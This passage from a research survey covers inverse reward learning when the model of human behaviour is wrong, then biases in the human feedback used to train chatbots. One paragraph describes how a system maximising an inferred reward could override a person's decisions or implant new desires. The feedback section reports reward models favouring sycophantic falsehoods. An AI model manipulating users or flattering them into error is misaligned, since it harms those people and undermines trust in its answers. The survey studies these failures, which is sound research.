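According to the theorem, the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two rewards. That bound is slightly too high in general, because an estimate in the middle of a range can be wrong by at most half the range, which makes the squared error at most a quarter of the squared range. The error is still large, but the construction is contrived, because real people's biases aren't tailored to the data a researcher collects.

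The encouraging theorem limits the average error:

E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̂)]

Here θ* is the true reward, written as a list of numbers, and θ̂ is the learner's estimate. The right-hand side compares π*, the person's real behaviour, with π̂, the behaviour the learner's model predicts for someone with the true reward. It averages the difference over the situations the person encounters.

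The bound depends on a condition called strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward numbers, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once an action starts becoming less likely as a reward number rises, it can't become more likely again. For example, making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers it more likely to choose vanilla.

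With unlimited data, the reasoning behind the bound is short:

1. Under the true reward, the learner's model fits the behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by exactly the KL term.
2. The learner picks the reward that fits best, but it can't fit better than a perfect model. Its advantage over the true reward is therefore at most the KL term.
3. Because of the curvature, the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best-fitting reward. The squared distance to the true reward is therefore at most 2/c times the KL term.

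The earlier comparison of two answers, with a true reward difference of 1 and β = 1, shows how much protection this gives. For reward differences between −1 and 1, the learner's model has c ≈ 0.2.

| Shift η | Learner's estimate | Squared error | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| −2 | −1 | 4 | 4.7 |

The bound holds in both rows, but in the second the learner can still rank the answers in the wrong order. The damage is guaranteed to be limited only when the bias is small.

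The condition can also fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when a reward number is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Going up is therefore evidence for both low and high values, so the curve has two peaks.

Their experiments gave more reassuring results than the worst case. In three simulated grid worlds, people underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In the game Lunar Lander, simulated players misjudged how the craft responded to its engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. In both settings, small errors in predicted behaviour produced small errors in the inferred reward.

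Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players. As they moved the learner's model in steps from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward became more accurate. But in every experiment the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Human preferences are much harder to summarise, and a learner can get them wrong in many more ways.

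### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked exactly which departures from a model still allow a system to learn an acceptable reward. They assumed unlimited data and used two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a system has to choose between imperfect options.

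The table covers the three usual models. Under the third, maximum causal entropy, people seek reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random.

| Learner's model | Mistakes that preserve the best policies | Mistakes that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None, and even a correct model can fail |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best actions are always the most likely ones and every action has some chance | Only a wrong β |
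| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model can therefore meet the weaker standard even when people's mistakes don't follow the exponential formula, as long as the best action is still the most common one in every state. Many systematic biases break this condition. For example, the procrastinator's most common action is to wait, even when working would be better.

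None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), by the same researchers, measures how large the resulting errors can be. It removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking of policies, rescales the rest to a standard size, and measures the distance between the results on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. For any error in the discount factor or in beliefs about what actions lead to, however small, there is some true reward for which the distance is at least 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it.

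In a made-up example, a person slightly likes a shop, and visiting it is worth 0.5 to them. The visit requires a deposit of 90, and they get 100 back one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.90, the visit is worth 0.5 − 90 + 90 = 0.5, so with β = 1 they go 62% of the time. A learner that assumes γ = 0.91 values the refund at 91. To explain the same 62%, it has to infer that the shop is worth −0.5, meaning that the person dislikes it. With larger deposits and refunds, an even smaller error in γ would have the same effect.

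A learner can also be wrong about which options people have, an error researchers call choice-set misspecification. If a commuter always takes the bus because there is no train, a learner whose model includes a train will infer that they dislike trains. Under the Boltzmann model, each further bus trip strengthens the inferred dislike. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic. Overestimating what people know can mislead a learner similarly, as when Beth may not have known the noodle shop was shut.

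### Do these results contradict the bound?

One set of theorems bounds the damage a modelling error can do, and the other shows that tiny errors can do great damage. The two sets are compatible because they measure different things.

In the shop example, a small error in the discount factor leads to a large error in predicted behaviour. Given the true reward, the learner's model predicts that the person will visit 82% of the time, when they actually visit 62%. The bound from Hong and colleagues depends on the error in predicted behaviour, so it allows for a large mistake. They also use the error in the discount factor to limit the error in behaviour, but this limit can be too loose to help. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a KL divergence of 167, while the KL divergence between the 62% and 82% visit rates is about 0.1.

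The two groups also measure errors in the reward differently. Suppose a person values A over B by 0.01, and the learner infers that they value B over A by 0.01. With β = 1, the person would choose A 50.25% of the time under the true reward and 49.75% under the inferred one, which is almost the same behaviour. The squared error is only 0.0004, but the ranking is reversed, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. This is why they can prove that even a tiny change in behaviour can lead to a very large error, whichever continuous model the learner uses.

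Which measure is more useful depends on what the system does next. If it only chooses between A and B for this person, they lose 0.01 from the mistake. If it then produces as much of B as it can in some new setting, even a tiny error that reverses the sign could do a lot of harm.

Skalse and Abate prove that some reward functions lead to large errors, but not that such functions are common. They note in their 2023 paper that restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For instance, if only a single step can ever earn a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Hong and colleagues' experiments were restricted in much the same way, with one unknown number each.

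Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and that Hong and colleagues never establish how often log-concavity holds. Both objections are fair. The bound supports working on better models of people when the learner needs to find out only a few things and will apply them in a familiar setting, but it doesn't guarantee that better predictions will reveal what people want in general.

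### Learning from several imperfect people

Two papers from 2026 change part of this account. One concerns the use of a learned reward in new settings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that even a correct model of the person can't guarantee that the reward will work in a new setting when the behaviour comes from only one environment. Researchers can get round this by watching the same person in environments that work differently, such as roads with different amounts of grip.

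*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing which environments to use. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. Villin and colleagues also report that if the demonstrator departs from the assumed model, their guarantee still holds, with an added error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. The guarantee concerns how well the resulting policy performs, which makes it more useful than a limit on the distance between reward functions. However, it relies on the reward being a weighted sum of known features, and the added error may be large for a strongly biased person.

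Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, need only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, not a model of people's mistakes. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so each new demonstrator can rule out more candidates. If the demonstrators vary enough, this can identify rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to following it.

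A test of the method used a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts and up to 20 demonstrators, each of whom knew only one shortcut. It measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward. With the method, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With a maximum-entropy learner, which assumes noisy rationality, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When there were 20 demonstrators, 19 of them ignored any given shortcut, and the maximum-entropy learner treated this common behaviour as desirable.

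The method also worked in a test with a small language model and simulated demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for a correct solution than for a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy learner.

In practice, researchers may not know how far each demonstrator falls short. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, which requires some independent way to judge the results. The method also depends on people making different mistakes. If every demonstrator puts off work until the last day, a reward function under which waiting is best will satisfy all their limits, and adding more procrastinators won't rule it out.

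## Can a machine tell a person's values from their biases by watching what they do?

A person who always takes cake over salad may love cake, or they may care more about their health but give in to temptation every time. In the second case, a system that keeps serving them cake is catering to a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a machine can't tell which explanation is right from behaviour alone, however much it observes. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

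### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a planner p and a reward function R, which together produce a policy π = p(R). A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if it produces exactly the policy that the machine observes. At least four pairs are compatible with always taking cake:

| Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | Better dish to serve |
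|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest reward | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest reward | Salad |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake by rote, whatever the rewards | Either |
| 1 now, −2 later | 0 | Ignores anything that happens later | Salad |

The list could be extended beyond four. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function therefore remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

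A Bayesian learner runs into the same problem. To work out how likely the behaviour is under a given reward function, it has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

P(p), the prior probability of each planner, has to come from a source other than the behaviour. Suppose a learner initially assigns equal probabilities to the person loving and hating cake. If it gives a 90% probability to the planner that picks the best option and 10% to the one that picks the worst, seeing the person take cake raises the probability that they love cake to 90%. If it gives each planner 50%, that probability stays at 50%. In both cases, seeing the person take cake again leaves the probability unchanged.

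Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the order of preferences stays the same. Different reward functions can also lead to the same best policy in one environment, but researchers can often tell them apart by watching the person in other environments. Neither fact resolves the ambiguity that arises when the planner is also unknown.

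In a 2020 podcast interview, Daniel Filan suggested to Rohin Shah, who had worked on this problem, that eating cake is weak evidence about how much people value their lives, because the same people wear seat belts. Shah replied that a learner that assumed people were perfectly rational could conclude that they mind dying in a car crash but don't mind dying from eating cake. A learner can always explain a conflict between two choices by adding another distinction to the reward function.

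Even a complete description of how an agent works may not reveal its values. A 2017 forum post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a hypothetical agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Three accounts of its values fit its full program. The agent may value pressing the first button, and the switch overrides that value, as coercive brain surgery might. It may value pressing the second, and the switch frees it from an unwelcome obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys.

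### How much could a system get wrong?

Regret is the difference between the reward from the best possible policy and the reward from the system's policy. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1. Regret is highest, at 2 per meal, when one dish is worth 1 to the person, the other is worth −1, and the system serves the wrong one. A system that always serves cake risks this much regret, because the person may hate cake and always pick the worst option. Alternating between the dishes guarantees an average regret of no more than 1, and no policy has a better guarantee.

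Every policy has some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Under the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the system's policy falls somewhere between the two. Its regret is its distance from the best policy. Reversing every sign in the function makes the worst policy the best, so the system's regret becomes its distance from the original worst policy. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one must be half the gap or more. Observing a person's behaviour can't rule out either version of the reward function.

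Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about systems that receive a corrupted reward signal. The bound describes the worst case and gives equal weight to the anti-rational cake-hater and the cake-lover. We dismiss the cake-hater because of what we believe about how people plan, since nothing in the record of their meals rules them out.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

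Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then compare three "degenerate" pairs with the person's real planner and reward function:

- a planner that follows the observed policy by rote, with a reward of zero for everything;
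- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- the same pair with both parts reversed, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward and the policy's actions earn −1.

Their argument that these pairs are close to the simplest possible has three steps.

1. Any compatible pair can generate the behaviour with one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
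2. A program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to become any of the degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore only slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, if they are more complex at all.

For example, suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour is 10,000 bits long and each conversion takes at most 50 bits. Every compatible pair then needs at least 9,950 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 10,050. If the person's real planner and reward function take 12,000 bits to describe, a learner that prefers short descriptions will choose a degenerate pair.

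The true pair of planner and reward function also has an opposite that is nearly as simple. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the behaviour stays the same and the description grows by only a few symbols. Choosing the simplest pair therefore can't reliably distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

### Where the argument is weakest

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the person's true planner and reward function, and the simplest answer would then be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the conversions between planner-reward pairs are short, but how short they must be is a matter of intuition. This gap in the proof is little help in practice, because the designer would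 already have to know the person's values.

The claim that the true pair is complex is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. One concerns anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating goals from errors.

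These points show that the true pair is complex, but the question is whether it is more complex than human behaviour, which is itself complex. If people's actions come from goals and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour might represent both. The true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and possibly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann's best reply is that the true pair also contains a measure of how far each choice falls short of the best one, and nobody has found a simple way to calculate that from behaviour.

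The published reviews from NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, show a similar dispute. One reviewer wrote that the submitted version hadn't justified its assumption about complexity, but found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

If the conjecture is false, the true pair might be simpler than the others, but perhaps only by a few symbols. By the usual rule, each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so a 10-bit advantage gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But a small change in the programming language could give that advantage to the opposite pair. Simplicity therefore seems an unsafe guide to values even if the conjecture is false.

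The same reasoning could also be applied to physics. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into the "laws" and leave the initial conditions empty, yet physicists still discover laws. An important difference is that physicists can run experiments that change the initial conditions while the laws stay the same, whereas someone who only watches a person can't change that person's goals while keeping their way of planning the same. An experimenter who sets the person's goal comes much closer to doing this.

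### How people read one another

Despite the theorem, people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong. For example, the subjects tested by Evans and colleagues attributed Alice's walk to the doughnut shop to temptation. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The assumption that people rarely pursue the opposite of what they want, for instance, is enough to rule out the anti-rational cake-hater.

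A designer could build such assumptions into a machine, but they have to describe what reasonable goals and mistakes look like, because a few prohibitions won't be enough. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a hybrid pair could still meet this requirement. Its planner could follow the policy by rote in half of all situations and, in the other half, seek a reward for doing what the policy prescribes.

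People only partly share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Shared assumptions may therefore be enough to recognise a moment of temptation, but not to settle how much risk a person ought to accept.

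Knowing how someone reached a decision can help show what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. If she called because her cards made a win likely, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's confidence convinced her that he had the better hand, she wants him to win. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

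### Does a system need to know exactly what people want?

In a more practical reply to the impossibility result, Shah told Filan he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly wouldn't work. He preferred a system that behaves like a good personal assistant, remaining unsure what its user wants and asking questions to find out. To plan a city, it might read about urban design, survey future residents and check its plans with the person who requested them. He thought inferring goals from demonstrations would be much less than a fifth of the work.

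This approach avoids the worst case, because the half-maximal bound applies to a system that can learn nothing more about the person's reward function. A system that can ask "cake or salad?" and let the person change the order afterwards still needs assumptions to interpret the answers, but a mistaken assumption does less damage when the person can correct its effects.

The opposite approach is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximises its estimate of an irrational person's reward gains by overriding that person's decisions. At a minimum, it could make them act like a perfect maximiser of their own reward. It might do even better by its own measure by giving them a new desire that is easy to satisfy, as long as it assigned some probability to that desire being what they really want. Manipulative advertising is a mild example, in which a system persuades people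 to buy a product and then concludes from their purchases that they like it.

### Learning the biases from data

If some assumptions are unavoidable, researchers can ask how few are enough. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of specifying them. They started by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the opposite pair, so they tested two ways of adding to it:

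- **Known rewards.** The learner knows what the person wants in some tasks. It works out how they plan from those tasks and uses the result to infer their rewards in the others.
- **Near-optimal planning.** The learner doesn't know any of the rewards but assumes that the person plans fairly well.

In both versions, a neural network called a value iteration network represents the planner. Its layers imitate the repeated Bellman calculation, but it can learn its own version of where each action leads, so it can represent a planner with distorted expectations. The network is differentiable, so the researchers can calculate how a small change in any of its numbers would affect its predictions. This lets them adjust either the planner or the rewards to match the behaviour while holding the other fixed.

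When the learner was given some of the rewards, it did these two steps in turn. In the near-optimal version, the researchers first trained the planner network to imitate simulated agents that planned perfectly. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to match the person's behaviour, expecting the planner to stay close to where it began.

The tests placed simulated people in 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some people planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. Each of these six types also had a noisy version. The learner received 8,000 examples of behaviour and, in the version with known rewards, the rewards for 7,000 of them. The researchers then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the highest possible true reward it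 earned. The table shows their results averaged over the six types.

| Learner | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from perfect planning and then adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Network that adapts with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
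| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

The learner with no starting assumption shows that the impossibility result matters in practice. Its reward function earned about as much as an arbitrary one would, but its planner and reward function together predicted behaviour well. When the simulated person planned perfectly, this learner predicted 72% of their moves in new grids with the same rewards, compared with 62% for the learner with known rewards and 64% for the one that started from perfect planning.

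Learning the planner made the system more reliable. Each fixed assumption did badly on one group of people, while both learned planners did fairly well on both groups. Knowing some of the rewards helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters, raising the score from about 76% to 99%. Elsewhere it made little difference, and sometimes the learner without known rewards did better. Shah told Filan that he had expected a larger advantage.

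Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network did more harm than learning the biases did good. For a person who planned perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98% of the possible reward, and the network that learned from known rewards earned 87%. The table supports their conclusion only for people whose choices had no noise. The exact calculation earned less than half the possible reward for four of the six noisy types. Over all twelve types it averaged 72%, while the network averaged about 90%.

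The grids were also an easy test of whether a learner can separate values from biases. As Shah explained to Filan, success depended mainly on finding the square with the highest reward. An overconfident person who takes a risky route to that square still reveals where it is, so a learner can misunderstand the bias and still score well. The exact calculation scored 96% on people without noise, even though five of the six types of person were biased. A task in which people regularly settle on the wrong goal would be a harder test.

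### Learning directly from known rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do without the planner. They train a network to infer reward functions directly from people's behaviour, using examples that pair the two. The network first summarises several examples of behaviour on a task, then predicts the reward of any state in that task. On the grid problems from Shah and colleagues, a version of this method came close to the maximum score for every type of simulated person.

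In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured, reaching towards the goal without picking anything up. Schwarzer and colleagues scored the results so that 0 meant no progress from the starting distance and 1 meant reaching the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less.

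The method can learn even from behaviour that is consistently wrong. In one set of simpler tasks, the demonstrator reached for a point offset from the goal, in the extreme case its mirror image. This resembles the person who always picks the worst option, but here the rewards are known, so the network learns the pattern and reverses it. This works only if different goals lead to different behaviour, since the network could not infer the goal from a demonstrator that always went to the same point.

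Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method's estimates approach the best possible from the available behaviour. The proof holds only if the people the method is used on behave like the people it learned from. If the training examples came from people who eat cake out of habit, the network would also attribute a cake-lover's eating to habit.

The larger difficulty is obtaining the true rewards. In the main robot experiments, a simulator supplied 10,000 labelled states for each of 1,280 tasks, or 12.8 million labels. When the demonstrations were difficult, the pick-and-place robot scored 0.78 with all these labels and 0.02 with 100 labels for each of 80 tasks. For real people, someone would have to decide what each person wanted before training began. The method therefore still relies on normative assumptions, but they are in the labels instead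 of a model of the planner.

### What else can separate values from biases?

Economists have a similar problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they infer people's rewards and beliefs from a series of decisions, such as when to replace a car. Rawat and Rust explain in their 2026 review that behaviour supplies fewer numbers than the model contains. With two situations and two actions, for example, behaviour gives only two numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. The model has four rewards, four beliefs about where the actions lead and a discount factor.

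A reward function that gives each action the logarithm of its probability always fits the behaviour perfectly. If someone takes cake 90% of the time and salad otherwise, cake is worth −0.11 and salad −2.30, and a Boltzmann model with those rewards predicts cake 90% of the time. This is a noisy version of the degenerate pair that rewards a person for doing whatever they already do, and it does not explain why they do it.

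A common solution is to assume that the reward for one action in each situation is known. If the beliefs and the discount factor are also known, behaviour then determines the other rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, who assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. But some readers may feel compelled to finish what they start. If giving up is worth −2 to a reader and the next episode is worth 1, the episode will appear to be worth 3 in a one-off choice. The model would fit the reader's choices perfectly, but its estimate of enjoyment would include the compulsion.

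Tasks with known rewards let researchers study how a person plans. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win each game. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and beliefs follow a fairly simple pattern, players' choices of where to serve reveal how they think each serve affects their chances of winning. Because the researchers have already specified the goal, they can attribute an unusual choice to an unusual belief.

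Goals are harder to fix in ordinary life. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give twice the chance of a prize and should be worth twice as much as one. This avoids the problem that a second thousand pounds may matter less to someone than the first. But it assumes that people value a chance in proportion to its probability, and prospect theory holds that they often don't, so an experimenter who used tickets to measure biases about probability could misread the results.

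Observing a person in different environments can help distinguish reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in a single setting. Suppose a person receives a bonus whenever they arrive at a certain place and loses an equivalent amount when they leave. The payments cancel out, so they don't affect the person's choices. A learner might build the average effect of these payments into its reward function. If the chances of arriving there then change, the payments no longer cancel and the learner's predictions go wrong.

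Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can identify someone's rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect their choices, by watching them in two sufficiently different environments. They also cite a proof that an observer can identify both the rewards and the discount factor by watching experts who plan over different horizons. Both proofs assume that people maximise reward, with some randomness, and that they want the same things throughout. The proofs remove the ambiguity about rewards by making the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

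Observing someone in varied settings can still provide evidence of bias if the learner considers only plausible planners. Suppose the cake-eater orders salad whenever they have to choose a week ahead. A consistent cake-lover wouldn't do this, but a hyperbolic discounter might. A planner that picks salad in advance and cake on the day purely by rote would also fit these choices, so the learner needs some reason to consider it less likely.

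**Measured beliefs** can show whether a surprising choice comes from a mistaken expectation. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This makes rewards easier to infer, but it rules out optimism, pessimism and the illusion of control. Researchers can instead ask people what they expect. The graduate student could say how long the paper should take, and Beth could say whether she knew the noodle shop was closed. The answers help only if the beliefs people report are the ones that guide their choices.

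**People's own statements** are the most direct evidence about their values. If the cake-eater says, "I wish I'd had the salad", the simplest reading is that the cake was a mistake. But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. The person may be sincere, or may want to seem health-conscious in front of friends. To learn from such statements, a system has to assume that people usually know their goals and tell the truth about them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. If the cake-eater praises salad on Monday and defends cake on Friday, the two statements alone don't determine which one the system should act on.

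## Which biases are found in the human feedback that trains language models?

When a contractor picks the better of two chatbot answers, the choice also reflects the contractor's values, and a standard reward model is trained on thousands of such choices as if they were unbiased. To show that the choices are biased, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the raters. For factual claims they have one, because an expert can check whether an answer that raters call accurate is true. The evidence is therefore strongest for biases that make raters miss factual errors. It is weaker for preferences about style, which raters might endorse on reflection, and weakest for moral judgements.

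### Length and format

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) cites earlier findings that the length of an answer correlates with whether raters prefer it. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so the correlation alone doesn't establish a bias. A preference for wordy answers that are wrong is stronger evidence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes a study in which Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Of these answers, 52% contained errors, yet people preferred them to human answers 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to ChatGPT's verbose, chatty style.

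These studies tested for biases that researchers already suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks each text down into a few recognisable features, and checked which features predicted raters' choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the predictable signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts, such as an answer having several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

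Raters may like headers because they help people find what they need, which would be reasonable, or only because they make an answer look thorough, which would be a mistake. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where visitors compare chatbots, acknowledges that style is hard to separate from genuine preference when visitors can ask anything. It also warns that the opening of an answer can influence the vote too much, and that a fast reply may seem more reliable than a slow one with the same content.

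### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence directly. They gave crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides, almost all written by language models. In a first experiment with 900 texts, one group marked specific errors and another gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on these scores would learn only a weak penalty for such errors.

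The experiment also included decoys, which were answers to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though an answer's relevance does not affect its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their other judgements.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, which produced 1,500 new texts. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts.

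This is good evidence of a systematic bias, because the two groups judged the same question of fact and the crowdworkers erred in a predictable direction. Its main weakness is that the researchers whose judgments served as the standard knew the hypothesis. The evidence about training is more tentative. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but good answers may sound more confident. At equal quality scores, Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a model trained on preference scores by another method. The two models also differed in size and training data, so Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary.

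### Familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They based this on findings from cognitive psychology and checked it against preference datasets. For one dataset, HelpSteer, they used 6,874 pairs of answers, according to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model, one not yet trained on human feedback, would give it. Raters tended to prefer the more probable answer.

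Typicality, like a favored format, raises an answer's learned reward. The trained chatbot will therefore tell the more familiar of two equally funny jokes more often. Zhang and colleagues argue that this contributes to mode collapse, in which a model repeatedly gives much the same answer. Each rater's choice may be harmless, since a person loses little by hearing one familiar joke, but the harm appears when millions of people hear the same one.

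### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the most thoroughly studied of these biases. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices with a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

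P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ measures the feature's influence. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always first. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

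With everything else equal, no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a shift η of 0.24, which is too small to outweigh a large difference in quality but enough to decide between two answers that are otherwise close.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters can recognise a persuasive falsehood. Their prompts stated 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why, and one that convincingly agreed with it. Five people judged each pair. The crowdworkers usually chose the truthful answer, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. For the hardest ones, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

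The misconceptions in this experiment weren't the raters' own, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. The sycophantic answers more likely misled them, as assertive texts misled Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. The test was also deliberately difficult, because each sycophantic answer was the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

In a newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question how much of the preference for agreement is a bias, since a good answer should agree when a user says something true. They separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three datasets. In the first, HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own questions. The third, Community Alignment, recorded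 the choices of people in five countries and was designed to study differences in values.

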